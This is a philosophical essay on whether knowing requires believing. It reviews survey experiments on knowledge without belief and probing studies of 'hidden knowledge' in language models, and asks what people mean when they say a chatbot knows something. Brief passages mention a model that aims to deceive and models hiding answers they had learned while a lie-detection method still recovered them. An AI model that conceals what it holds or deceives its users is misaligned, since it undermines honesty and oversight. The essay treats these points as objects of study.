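Kate's panic might hide a belief that she would otherwise express. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, looked for cases in which nothing hid a belief in this way. In one story, a border collie named Cassie barks four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is. According to Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, 28% of the people who read it said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. Murray and colleagues also asked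 about a cash register and about God. Only 73% of those asked said that God believes that 2 + 2 = 4, even though God is supposed to know everything.

Their most striking result came from a story about Karen, a first-year student whose parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but in her physics exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and gets full marks. Of the participants, 46% said Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. Of those who said she knows it, 85% did not say she believes it.

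This is hard to explain by saying that people overlooked dispositional belief, because Karen isn't flustered and would reject the claim on any ordinary day. But the story says that she "holds" that the earth does not revolve around the sun, which comes close to telling readers what she believes. Readers who attributed knowledge to her may also have meant only that she knows what the course teaches, as an atheist might know that Jonah spent three days inside a fish.

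Murray and colleagues explain the results by saying that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent. Gruber (2023), in *Either you know or you've gotta believe*, quotes their definition: to believe a proposition, a person must be assenting to it now, have assented to it in the past without disavowing it since, or be disposed to assent to it. This allows for beliefs that a person isn't currently thinking about. Murray and colleagues leave open what assent is, but suggest that it might be a feeling of conviction.

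The assent explanation fits Karen, who rejects what she writes. It may also fit Cassie, since people may doubt that a dog assents to anything. Ryle's distinction fits Cassie less well, because nothing in the story suggests that she uses her arithmetic inconsistently. Kate's case is harder to explain by assent, because she recited the date to a friend a few hours before the exam and so had assented to it. She should therefore count as believing it, unless calling an answer a guess counts as disavowing it, but most people said that she did not believe it.

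### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri think that "believe" has two senses that the earlier experiments mixed up. A *thin* belief is just representing something as true and storing it as information. A *thick* belief adds something, such as liking that it is true, openly endorsing it, or acting consistently with it. Their example is a politician who can explain in detail why an aid bill is important but does nothing to support it when it comes to a vote. He has a thin belief that the bill is important, but perhaps not a thick one. They argue that knowledge entails thin belief, and that people who deny that Karen believes what she knows have thick belief in mind.

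They tested this in two ways. For one group, they changed the story so that the character endorsed the answer. In the new versions, Karen tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence, and Cassie barks the right number to help other dogs that get their sums wrong. For another group, they kept the original story but replaced "believe" in the question, asking whether "at least on some level" the character *thinks* the answer is true. More than 300 people took part in each experiment.

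| | Original | Character endorses the answer | Asked what she thinks "on some level" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen believes or thinks it | 11% | 61% | 66% |
| Karen knows it without believing or thinking it | 37% | 29% | 12% |
| Cassie believes or thinks it | 48% | 66% | 70% |
| Cassie knows it without believing or thinking it | 16% | 16% | 8% |

The original stories produced weaker results than Murray and colleagues found, with 37% rather than 46% attributing knowledge without belief to Karen, and 16% rather than 28% to Cassie. The Karen finding held up reasonably well, but the Cassie finding looks rather fragile.

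We learn little from adding the endorsement, because more people would think that Karen believes the theory after she defends it to her friends even if "believe" had a single meaning. Buckwalter and colleagues accept this and rely on the combination of the two tests. The endorsement also made many more people say that Karen *knows* the theory, which is why the proportion attributing knowledge without belief fell so little even though the proportion attributing belief rose by 50 points.

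The new question is more informative, but it makes two changes at once. It replaces "believe" with "think", and it adds "at least on some level", which could make almost any claim easier to accept. When Buckwalter and colleagues added the same phrase to the question about knowledge, the proportion saying that Karen knows the theory rose from 47% to 80%. The proportion attributing thinking was 81%, and only 8% attributed knowledge without attributing thinking. So there is still little difference between the answers when both questions include the phrase, but the phrase clearly makes people more willing to agree. Changing the verb to "think" had not been enough for Jamie or Juliet in the earlier study, which suggests that the added phrase explains much of the effect.

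Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether people would say that someone thinks something "on some level" even when it is a blind guess. In their example, Sloan has never attended a lecture or done any reading, and he picks the right answer in an astronomy exam at random. Only 28% said that Sloan thinks on some level that the answer is right, and 23% said that he believes it. People therefore distinguish a stored fact from a lucky guess even when asked what someone thinks on some level. In another experiment, each participant answered both questions about Karen. Of these participants, 52% said that she thinks on some level that the earth revolves around the sun, and 20% said that she believes it. This is probably the best evidence that the two questions measure different things, since it does not depend on comparing groups.

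Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had asked defenders of the entailment thesis for a positive argument, and Buckwalter and colleagues offer one. They argue that knowing something is a way of taking it to be true, and that thin belief requires only taking something to be true, so whoever knows something thinly believes it. But they describe thin belief both as taking something to be true and as storing it as information. Jean, Radford's original examinee, fits only the second description, because he has retained the date but does not take it to be right. If storage is enough, Jean has a thin belief and his case is not a counterexample to the thesis, but the thesis then requires so little that Radford might have accepted it. If Jean must also take the date to be true, then Buckwalter and colleagues are assuming what Radford denied, that knowing something always involves taking it to be true.

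A machine might also be able to store information. Buckwalter and colleagues remark that it sounds odd to say a computer "believes" something, but much less odd to say it "on some level thinks" it.

Two senses of belief may also be too few. Silva, in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, distinguishes thinking, conviction and certainty, each stronger than the one before. Someone can think that the bridge is closed without being convinced of it, and be convinced without being certain. Thick belief combines conviction with things that need not accompany it, such as emotion and action. For example, Tim might be convinced of the affair and hate that it is true.

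In a 2013 blog post, Schwitzgebel argued that the two sides had ended up fairly close. They agreed that knowing a fact requires it to register with a person in some way, but doesn't require the person to live by it. They disagreed about whether to call that weaker connection "belief".

### Whether people recognise knowledge before belief

These experiments examine what judgements people make, but psychologists have also studied how people reach them, and whether judgements of knowledge or of belief come first in childhood and in evolution. If knowledge is justified true belief, one might expect people to judge whether someone knows something by first judging whether the person believes it.

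Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, including Buckwalter and Turri, argued against this in "Knowledge before belief" (2021), holding that representing what others know is a more basic ability than representing what they believe. Children talk about knowing before they talk about believing, and they can say who knows what is in a box before they can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Adults are also quicker to judge what someone knows than what someone believes.

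Evidence from other primates supports the same conclusion. Pierre Jacob's essay *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, published by Cognition and Culture, reviews experiments in which monkeys and apes competed for food with a dominant animal or a human. The monkeys and apes took account of whether their rival knew where the food was. Some evidence suggests that great apes can also keep track of false beliefs, but there is none that monkeys can.

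This evidence challenges the idea that we identify knowledge by checking for belief first, but it does not count against the entailment thesis. A child can recognise a square before learning that all squares have equal diagonals. Similarly, a monkey could recognise that a rival knows where the food is without having any concept of belief, even if all knowers are believers.

It is also unclear whether monkeys and young children are recognising knowledge or only true belief. A rival that has seen the food has both, so a simple comparison with a rival that has not seen it cannot show which one they recognise. Hannes Rakoczy and Marina Proft argued in 2022 that the answer depends on what we mean by attributing knowledge. They held that a simple form of attribution appears early, but that the full form develops together with the understanding of false belief.

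Jacob's objections concern an earlier paper in which Phillips and Aron Norby proposed that an animal can read minds if it can track what others know and keep this separate from its own view of the world. Suppose Anne puts a banana in a box while Sally is away. Phillips and Norby say Anne can predict what Sally will do by removing the banana from her own map of the world. Jacob replies that the new map still contains only boxes and fruit and nothing about Sally's mind, so Anne must also attribute the map *to Sally*. He adds that to predict whether Sally will look for a banana, Anne needs to know whether Sally wants one, and wanting is not a factive state.

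Jacob also doubts that ignorance is a mental state. Sally might fail to know where the banana is because she has a false belief, because she has never thought about it, or because she has only made a lucky guess. These cases have little in common except that she doesn't know. Jacob's objections are good ones against the claim that tracking knowledge and ignorance is enough for reading minds, but they are much weaker against the claim that it comes first.

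### What speakers' answers can settle

In the surveys, a large minority of respondents, and sometimes a majority, describe people as knowing things they do not believe. This makes it hard to keep calling the entailment thesis obvious, if that means obvious to competent speakers of English. Anyone who wants to dismiss those answers as confused needs to say what the confusion is, as Rose and Schaffer try to do.

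Gruber takes the much bigger step of arguing from the figures of 77% and 41% that knowledge without belief is possible, and so that the thesis is false. But in other experiments between 10% and 20% of people said that someone knew something false, and few philosophers have concluded that falsehoods can be known. Speakers can misapply a word or use it loosely. The encyclopedia entry on belief also warns against confusing the word "belief", or the concept, with the mental state. People's answers about Kate are evidence of how they use the word, and only indirectly of her mental state.

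The same caution applies to the results on the other side. Rose and Schaffer say their results confirm that knowledge entails dispositional belief, but the thesis is that knowledge without dispositional belief is impossible. Even if most people attribute both to Kate, somebody else might have the knowledge without the belief. Researchers also haven't agreed on how many participants would have to dissent to count against the thesis. Murray and colleagues treated anything up to 20% as noise, while Buckwalter and colleagues chose 15%, because roughly that many people attribute knowledge of falsehoods.

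The surveys show that many English speakers are willing to say "she knows it but doesn't believe it," and that their willingness depends heavily on which kind of belief they have in mind.

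## Language models that hold answers they do not give

Jean had retained the year of Elizabeth's death, but he took his answer for a guess. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models. They use the term "hidden knowledge" for correct answers that they can recover better from a model's internal states than from its outputs. If models know these answers without believing them, Radford has thousands of counterexamples to the entailment thesis. But it is doubtful that models know these answers, and also doubtful that they fail to believe them.

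### Reading answers from the inside

The main tool is the probe, the kind of small classifier that read the Othello board. To build one, researchers label many answers as right or wrong, feed the answers to a model, and record the activations each one produces. They then fit a formula, often just a weighted sum, that separates the activations for right answers from those for wrong ones. This does not change the model, and the probe receives only the activations, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

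Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more facts than they express. They needed a measure of knowledge that would work for outputs and internal states alike. A single answer would not do, because the software draws answers by lottery. Instead they take a list of possible answers to a question, let some scoring method rate each one, and count how often a right answer beats a wrong one:

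K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Suppose the question is where the Majorelle Garden is. The list has three right answers ("Marrakesh", "Marrakech" and "the city of Marrakesh") and four wrong ones (Rabat, Casablanca, Fez and Agadir), which makes 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the scorer ranks "Marrakesh" first, Rabat second, the other two right answers next and the other three wrong ones last, it orders 10 pairs correctly, so K is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5. A K of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge.

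K therefore depends on the scorer. An external scorer can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal scorer can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal scorer yields a clearly higher K than every external one.

The experiment tested three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They used three external scorers: the model's probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The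 internal scorer was a probe trained on other questions of the same four kinds.

The probe beat the best external scorer for every model and every kind of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma usually answered "BMW". These are three of the four sets of scores:

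| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, though it did produce "Volvo". For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter count, which also required that the model had produced no other phrasing of the right answer and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

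Some of these cases may be luck. The Volvo question had only six candidates, and a random ranking would put both right answers on top once in fifteen tries. Questions about spouses probably had many more candidates, which would make luck a less likely explanation. Luck can't explain why the probe did better on average across all the questions.

The 9% figure is evidence against another worry, that the probe had merely learned to recognise answers the model produces readily. Such a probe would have given low scores to answers that never came up. The worry arises because the probe's examples of right answers were all the model's first choices.

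### Whether the answers are really hidden

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to outperform every external scorer, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. A better way of reading the output might perform as well as the probe.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. In half of them, a single change had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. But given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe of the model's internal state would score the valid one higher 96% of the time.

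But the model's own output contained most of the same information. The model always scored "YES" above "NO", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, and comparing these margins picked out the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Raising the margin required for a "YES" increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt worked about as well. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about one percentage point.

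This doesn't refute the earlier result. K compares answers to the same question, so a general bias towards "True" would not lower it, and the probe still beat the "True" scores. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, simple features such as length and format predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. That is a serious problem for many probing studies, but probably less so when the answers are all names of spouses or record labels. *Inside-Out* therefore seems to have found hidden knowledge, in its sense of the term, but it tested only one wording of each question, on models far weaker than today's best.

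### Failed recall and confident error

A model can also have trouble recalling a fact that it expresses in other contexts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which ran in the opposite direction from the text. For example, a model might be able to answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

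GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, two of the leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed on 11–12% when they reasoned. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. Reversed questions were also harder, except when the models could choose from a list of answers.

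With reasoning, these and similar models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues propose that some hidden knowledge consists of such stored facts, which the right context would bring out. A model with this kind of knowledge is more like Kate, whose mind went blank in the exam, than like Jean.

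Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, picked questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the prompt around each question. The model got the answer wrong in 3–14% of cases, even when the new prompt only asked it to be accurate. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

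Simhi and colleagues checked whether the models still had the right answers by "steering" them, which means adding a pattern to their activations to make them more like those typical of correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the models had previously got right, but only 5–7% on questions they had always got wrong. The difference is good evidence that the models still stored the answers to the first group of questions. But most of the errors remained, and the small success with the second group means either that the test for missing knowledge fails to detect some stored facts or that steering sometimes produces a correct answer by luck.

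### When an internal state is like a belief

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones has found some difference between them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating what it finds as something like a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The states should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
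- **Coherence.** They should fit together. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading them should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- **Use.** The model should rely on them, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs, to work out what to output.

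A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects truth, because many other properties go along with truth in a set of well-established facts. The probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. For example, in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, which is about chance. The blog post *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* describes their tests, which used the model LLaMA 30b.

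Later probes are much more accurate on negation. Villuri and colleagues trained one that ranked a valid conclusion above its negation-based counterpart 99.4% of the time. But a probe without access to the premises still reached 93.3%, so much of this success came from how implausible the negated sentences sounded. A harder test swaps the roles in a sentence, as in "Ann paid Bob" and "Bob paid Ann". Accuracy on this test was 91.5% with the premises and 59.2% without them, which is better evidence that the model had worked out what followed from the premises.

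Uniformity is still a weak point. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for truthfulness carry over only between tasks that require similar skills. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it says is true. One class of false answers produced activations that largely overlapped with those of true answers. Servedio (2025) adds that earlier studies often relied on artificial sentences, which are a poor guide to the text that models write.

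A model that fails the uniformity condition could still have beliefs, though. Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition partly because a single method of reading beliefs would be useful to researchers, and they accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way.

Whether the model uses the information matters more here. As Millière and Buckner point out, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. For instance, a model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects when researchers erased information about singular and plural. Beliefs are harder to test this way because their effects depend on goals. A model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will output something different.

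### Comparing a model with Jean

Radford's argument that Jean knows the date began with memory, and models do well on this point. The probe in *Inside-Out* had not seen the test questions in training, so its information about who makes the Volvo B58 had to come from Gemma. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adds a check, using a method for detecting which of several answers a model recognises. The method worked well on facts the model had learned, but after further training had removed those facts, it did no better than on unfamiliar questions.

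Jean's success was also no accident, because he answered from what he had retained. A model that answers a question correctly six times out of six seems to match him in this. But in the most striking cases of hidden knowledge, the model never gives the correct answer, so it has no success to explain. The probe picks out the answer instead. The nearest equivalent would be a Jean who never came up with 1603 in a thousand attempts, but whose brain scan changed whenever someone mentioned that year.

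Jean was also fairly certain that he was wrong, and it is difficult to say whether a model is ever in that state. Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being "True". The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, slightly more likely wrong than right, and everything else far lower. A perfect K requires only that the answers be ranked in the right order, so a model could achieve it even if every answer scored as probably wrong. Jean might have been like this too, if 1603 seemed unlikely to him but more likely than any other year.

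None of these numbers is clearly the model's own confidence, for the reasons that Keeling and Street gave. The model's wording may be no better a guide to its confidence. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that expressed *more* uncertainty about questions it knew than about those it did not, because such expressions are a literary convention in its training texts. The closest match to Jean may be the many correct answers that Simhi and colleagues found to have low certainty, although low certainty in an answer falls well short of taking it to be wrong.

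Finally, Jean sincerely denied that he knew any English history. Models can deny knowing things too, but a denial is sincere only if the speaker believes it, so a model's denial can't show that it lacks a belief until we know whether it has any beliefs. Some denials would even count in favour of belief. When models hid answers they had learned, Dingeto could still read the right one from their internal states. The method is based on a forensic test in which a suspect reacts to a detail that only the guilty person would recognise, and a suspect who hides what he recognises presumably believes it.

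### Information that the model does not use

A probe learns from thousands of labelled answers what a model's activations look like when an answer is correct, but the model itself may not use that pattern. In that case, the information would be in the model, but the model would not know the answer in any ordinary sense. Similarly, an X-ray can show a radiologist a fracture that the patient knows nothing about, even though all the information comes from the patient's body.

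K does not establish a connection between the stored answer and anything the model does. Gemma could have the maker of the B58 stored without this affecting its answers about what else the company makes or where to order spare parts. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately leave related facts out of their measure, so K can be 1 whether or not there is any such effect. Some philosophers define knowledge as the ability to be guided by facts, and on their view an answer that could never guide anything would not be known.

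A thousand samples from one prompt do not show that the model never gives the answer. If it gives the answer after a little reasoning or in a different context, then it can use the answer after all, and the case for knowledge becomes much stronger. This also strengthens the case for belief, because Rose and Schaffer's argument that Kate believed the date would apply to the model too.

Hidden knowledge is hard to use as evidence against the entailment thesis. If storing an answer is enough to know it, it is also enough to believe it in the thin sense. If belief requires the answer to affect what the model does, it is hard to see why knowledge should require less. Radford could reply that Jean used the date, since he gave it as his answer while refusing to accept it. That reply isn't available for a model that never produces the answer.

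## What people mean when they say a computer or chatbot knows

Researchers use the term "hidden knowledge" for answers that a model rarely or never gives. Most people who say that a chatbot knows something are thinking of an answer it has just given them. This usage may support the idea of knowledge without belief, depending on what they mean by "knows" and whether they would also say that the chatbot believes its answer.

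### How people rate chatbots and robots

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 470 American adults in November 2024 and another 604 in August 2025, none of them computer scientists. Participants rated how capable language models are of various things, including knowing and believing, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

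The first survey covered 40 capacities, and the researchers grouped those whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Knowing things" fell into a group with reasoning, remembering and doing computations, and "holding beliefs" into a different group with free will, self-awareness and various emotions. The two surveys shared ten capacities, five from each group. The five that included knowing averaged 5.6 in 2024 and 5.2 in 2025, while the five that included holding beliefs averaged 2.1 and 2.2.

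That is a big gap, but these are averages for groups, and the rating for belief alone could be higher or lower. "Holding beliefs" also suggests having convictions. People who doubt that ChatGPT has convictions might still agree that it believes Paris is in France.

In an experiment described in Scientific American, participants were willing to say that a robot "believes that triangles have three sides", but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. This suggests that people do not reserve "believes" for humans and animals. They seem to separate thinking from feeling more sharply than knowing from believing, and Chen's participants may have thought that "holding beliefs" requires feeling.

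Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found a similar divide when they asked 410 American adults about ChatGPT (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). Ten capacities related to intelligence, including knowing, averaged 59 on a scale from 1 to 100, while ten emotional capacities, such as fear and hope, averaged 12. The survey did not include believing, so it cannot show that people grant ChatGPT knowledge while denying it beliefs.

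Answering a survey question is also different from saying something unprompted. Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues looked for verbs such as "knows" and "understands" paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". According to News From The States, they found fewer such pairings than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested.

### What philosophers and computer scientists say

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) put the question to 105 people, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The rest of each group was undecided or gave no clear answer.

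| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

These groups are small, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that anything non-human can know, so their doubts were mostly not about non-human knowers in general, though that question covered animals too.

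The survey does not show why so many philosophers said no. The most popular account of knowledge among them, favoured by 62%, was that it comes from intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues explain this as believing a truth because one is aiming at the truth. Someone who holds this view could deny that ChatGPT knows things either because it has no beliefs or because it has beliefs but does not aim at the truth. Only the first reason is relevant to the entailment thesis.

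84% of the philosophers rejected the survey's version of knowledge-first epistemology. However, the paper wrongly describes Williamson as thinking that truth is relative to the knower, so this result may not show much about what philosophers think of his actual view.

The paper came out in October 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Some respondents who said that models did not know anything "now" might answer differently today. Those who said no because they thought models had no beliefs would have less reason to change their minds, as would those who thought models could not know things even in theory.

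Machine-learning papers often use "know" in a much less demanding way. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __", and many later papers did the same. A model can pass this test with one correct answer, even if it names Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently. Some researchers have since required correct answers to rewordings or to related questions. For example, a model that knows which club Lionel Messi plays for should also name his league correctly.

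These papers use their terms inconsistently. Fierro and colleagues point out that one of them uses "model beliefs" and "models' internal knowledge" interchangeably. In another, Peter Hase and colleagues prefer to talk about belief, because knowledge as traditionally defined also requires justification. The surveys of the public might lead us to expect the reverse, that people would more readily say a model knows something than that it believes it.

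### Four ways to understand "it knows"

Suppose Nadia tells a friend, "ChatGPT knows where the Majorelle Garden is." She could mean at least four things:

- She may mean it literally, in the same sense as when she says it of a tour guide. In that case she should stand by the remark when challenged, and be happy to say that the guide and ChatGPT both know where the garden is.
- She may be using a metaphor, like someone who says that a car hates cold mornings. Then she should readily admit that she did not mean it literally, and be able to put it more plainly.
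- She may mean only that ChatGPT contains the information, as a library does. If so, she should be equally willing to say that a guidebook knows where the garden is, and it should not matter to her whether ChatGPT can use the information.
- She may be pretending, because it is easier to use a chatbot if you treat it as someone who knows things. Then she should deny that it knows anything when she steps back from the conversation, but carry on talking to it in the same way.

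Different people may mean different things when they say that a computer or chatbot knows something, and the same person may not always mean the same thing. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) makes this point about people who say that chatbots are conscious. The same words can express a sincere belief, a pretence or even a delusion.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people would prefer more cautious wording to "knew". Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and the story stated either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that he did not. Participants then rated four statements on the same screen: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it (in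 quotation marks), that he had information that it would be, and that he was aware of it.

If people had been speaking metaphorically about the robot, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" for the robot but not for the human. Stuart and Kneer found no significant difference between the two. This is only weak evidence against the metaphorical reading, because the story itself said that "Jarvis knows this". Participants may have been agreeing with the story, as a reader might agree that the wolf knew where Little Red Riding Hood was going. The robot could also "take his own decisions", which makes it more like a person than the chatbots of the time.

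It would be better to ask people about a real chatbot and then press them, but this needs care too. Many people say they know where their car is parked, then hesitate when asked whether they *really* know. If Nadia backs down about ChatGPT, we need to check whether she would have backed down just as quickly about the tour guide. She may also have meant the remark literally and then changed her mind about whether it was true.

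Another possible test is whether speakers still treat "knows" as factive. If the garden turned out to be in Rabat, Nadia would probably take back her claim that ChatGPT knew where it was, but this would not show that she had meant it literally. People would also take back "the thermostat knows it's cold in here" if they found the room was warm, and even in a children's story nobody can know that the treasure is in a cave if it isn't there. So "knows" can be factive even when it is used metaphorically or in pretence. Factivity mainly rules out that "knows" just means "says".

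The library comparison fits some research papers better than Nadia's case. Fierro and colleagues quote phrases such as "knowledge contained in language models", and a library can contain knowledge without knowing anything. But it would be odd to say that the city library knows where the Majorelle Garden is. People also rate models highly on a group of capacities that includes reasoning, and a library can't reason. A chatbot that answers new questions is more like a librarian who has read the books, although that comparison assumes a lot about the chatbot.

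There is some evidence of pretence. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. Datteri (2025) describes a long-standing view that people can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking it really has beliefs. Writers often illustrate this with Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's film of moving geometric shapes, which viewers described as chasing and bullying one another. However, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that although some talk about chatbots' minds is fun or roleplay, a significant number of users may really mean it.

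How people act might help to distinguish pretence from the other readings, since few people would follow directions from someone they only pretended knew the way. Colombatto and colleagues had participants guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT. When the two answers differed, participants switched 58% of the time, and those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were more likely to switch. Participants were apparently not just pretending that ChatGPT knew the answer, but their trust is still compatible with the library reading, since people would also rely on an atlas.

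None of this evidence establishes a single meaning. The literal reading seems at least as plausible as the others for ordinary remarks about a chatbot's answers, because "the guide and ChatGPT both know where it is" sounds natural. The library reading is more plausible for a paper that counts the facts stored in a model.

### McCarthy's case for ascribing minds to machines

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to say that a machine knows or believes something when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, a traveller might say that a booking program knows she wants a seat to Boston and could give her one, but won't.

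McCarthy considers the objection that someone with a complete listing of the program has no need to mention beliefs. He gives six reasons why they might still want to:

- We usually cannot observe the exact state of a program at a given moment, and its beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to describe what we do know about it.
- Simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow.
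- Beliefs may allow general conclusions about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations could provide.
- They may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so someone repairing the program can first identify a false belief and then look for its cause in the code.
- They may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

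These reasons apply even better to language models than to the programs of 1979. Nobody can work out what a model will answer by reading billions of weights, but we can easily predict what it will say about Marrakesh if we suppose it knows where the garden is. The reason about designers is the exception, because nobody wrote the model's information about Marrakesh into it.

McCarthy thought that even thermostats could have beliefs, and that a program for planning trips might have to ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books. The philosopher John Searle found this ridiculous. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy replied that it had three beliefs: that it was too hot, too cold, and just right.

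People can easily talk about almost anything as if it had a mind, and critics can reasonably say that this proves nothing. Stuart and Kneer make the same point about their own field, noting that even if people attribute mental states to machines as readily as to humans, they could be wrong to do so. *Deflating Deflationism* gives our natural reactions more weight, arguing that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to something that seems to have a mind unless there is evidence against doing so. But these reactions are not a very reliable guide, since even moving triangles can set them off.

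McCarthy also requires an ascription to distinguish the machine's present state from other states it could be in. "The thermostat thinks it's too cold" meets this requirement because the thermostat would be in a different state if the room were warmer. A mechanic who hears "The car doesn't want to start" learns only that it won't start.

A description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the earth. McCarthy would probably answer that some concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory. He imagines two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell, then watch a film and agree that he should have bent his knees. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and they do not need a more precise account of what would have happened if he had bent them.

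If "knows" works like this, there may be no further fact about whether a machine *really* knows something once our ordinary theory of minds applies to it. Searle would reject this, as would anyone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of internal state. But McCarthy's account does not support the idea of knowledge without belief, because he ascribes beliefs to machines as freely as knowledge.

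### Why literal knowledge would not rule out belief

If Nadia means her remark literally and it is true, then ChatGPT knows where the Majorelle Garden is. This would not show that ChatGPT knows without believing, because Nadia has said nothing about belief.

Nadia might go further and deny that ChatGPT believes it. She may think that a believer must feel convinced, or must care whether the garden is there. ChatGPT could lack belief in that sense and still have thin belief, which requires only storing the information as true. In discussing whether a computer could know things, Rapaport (2014) supposes that a computer believes a true proposition if it has that proposition stored in its database. If the computer had also deduced the proposition from stored axioms, it could have a justified true belief. On that account, any machine that knows something in the traditional sense also believes it.

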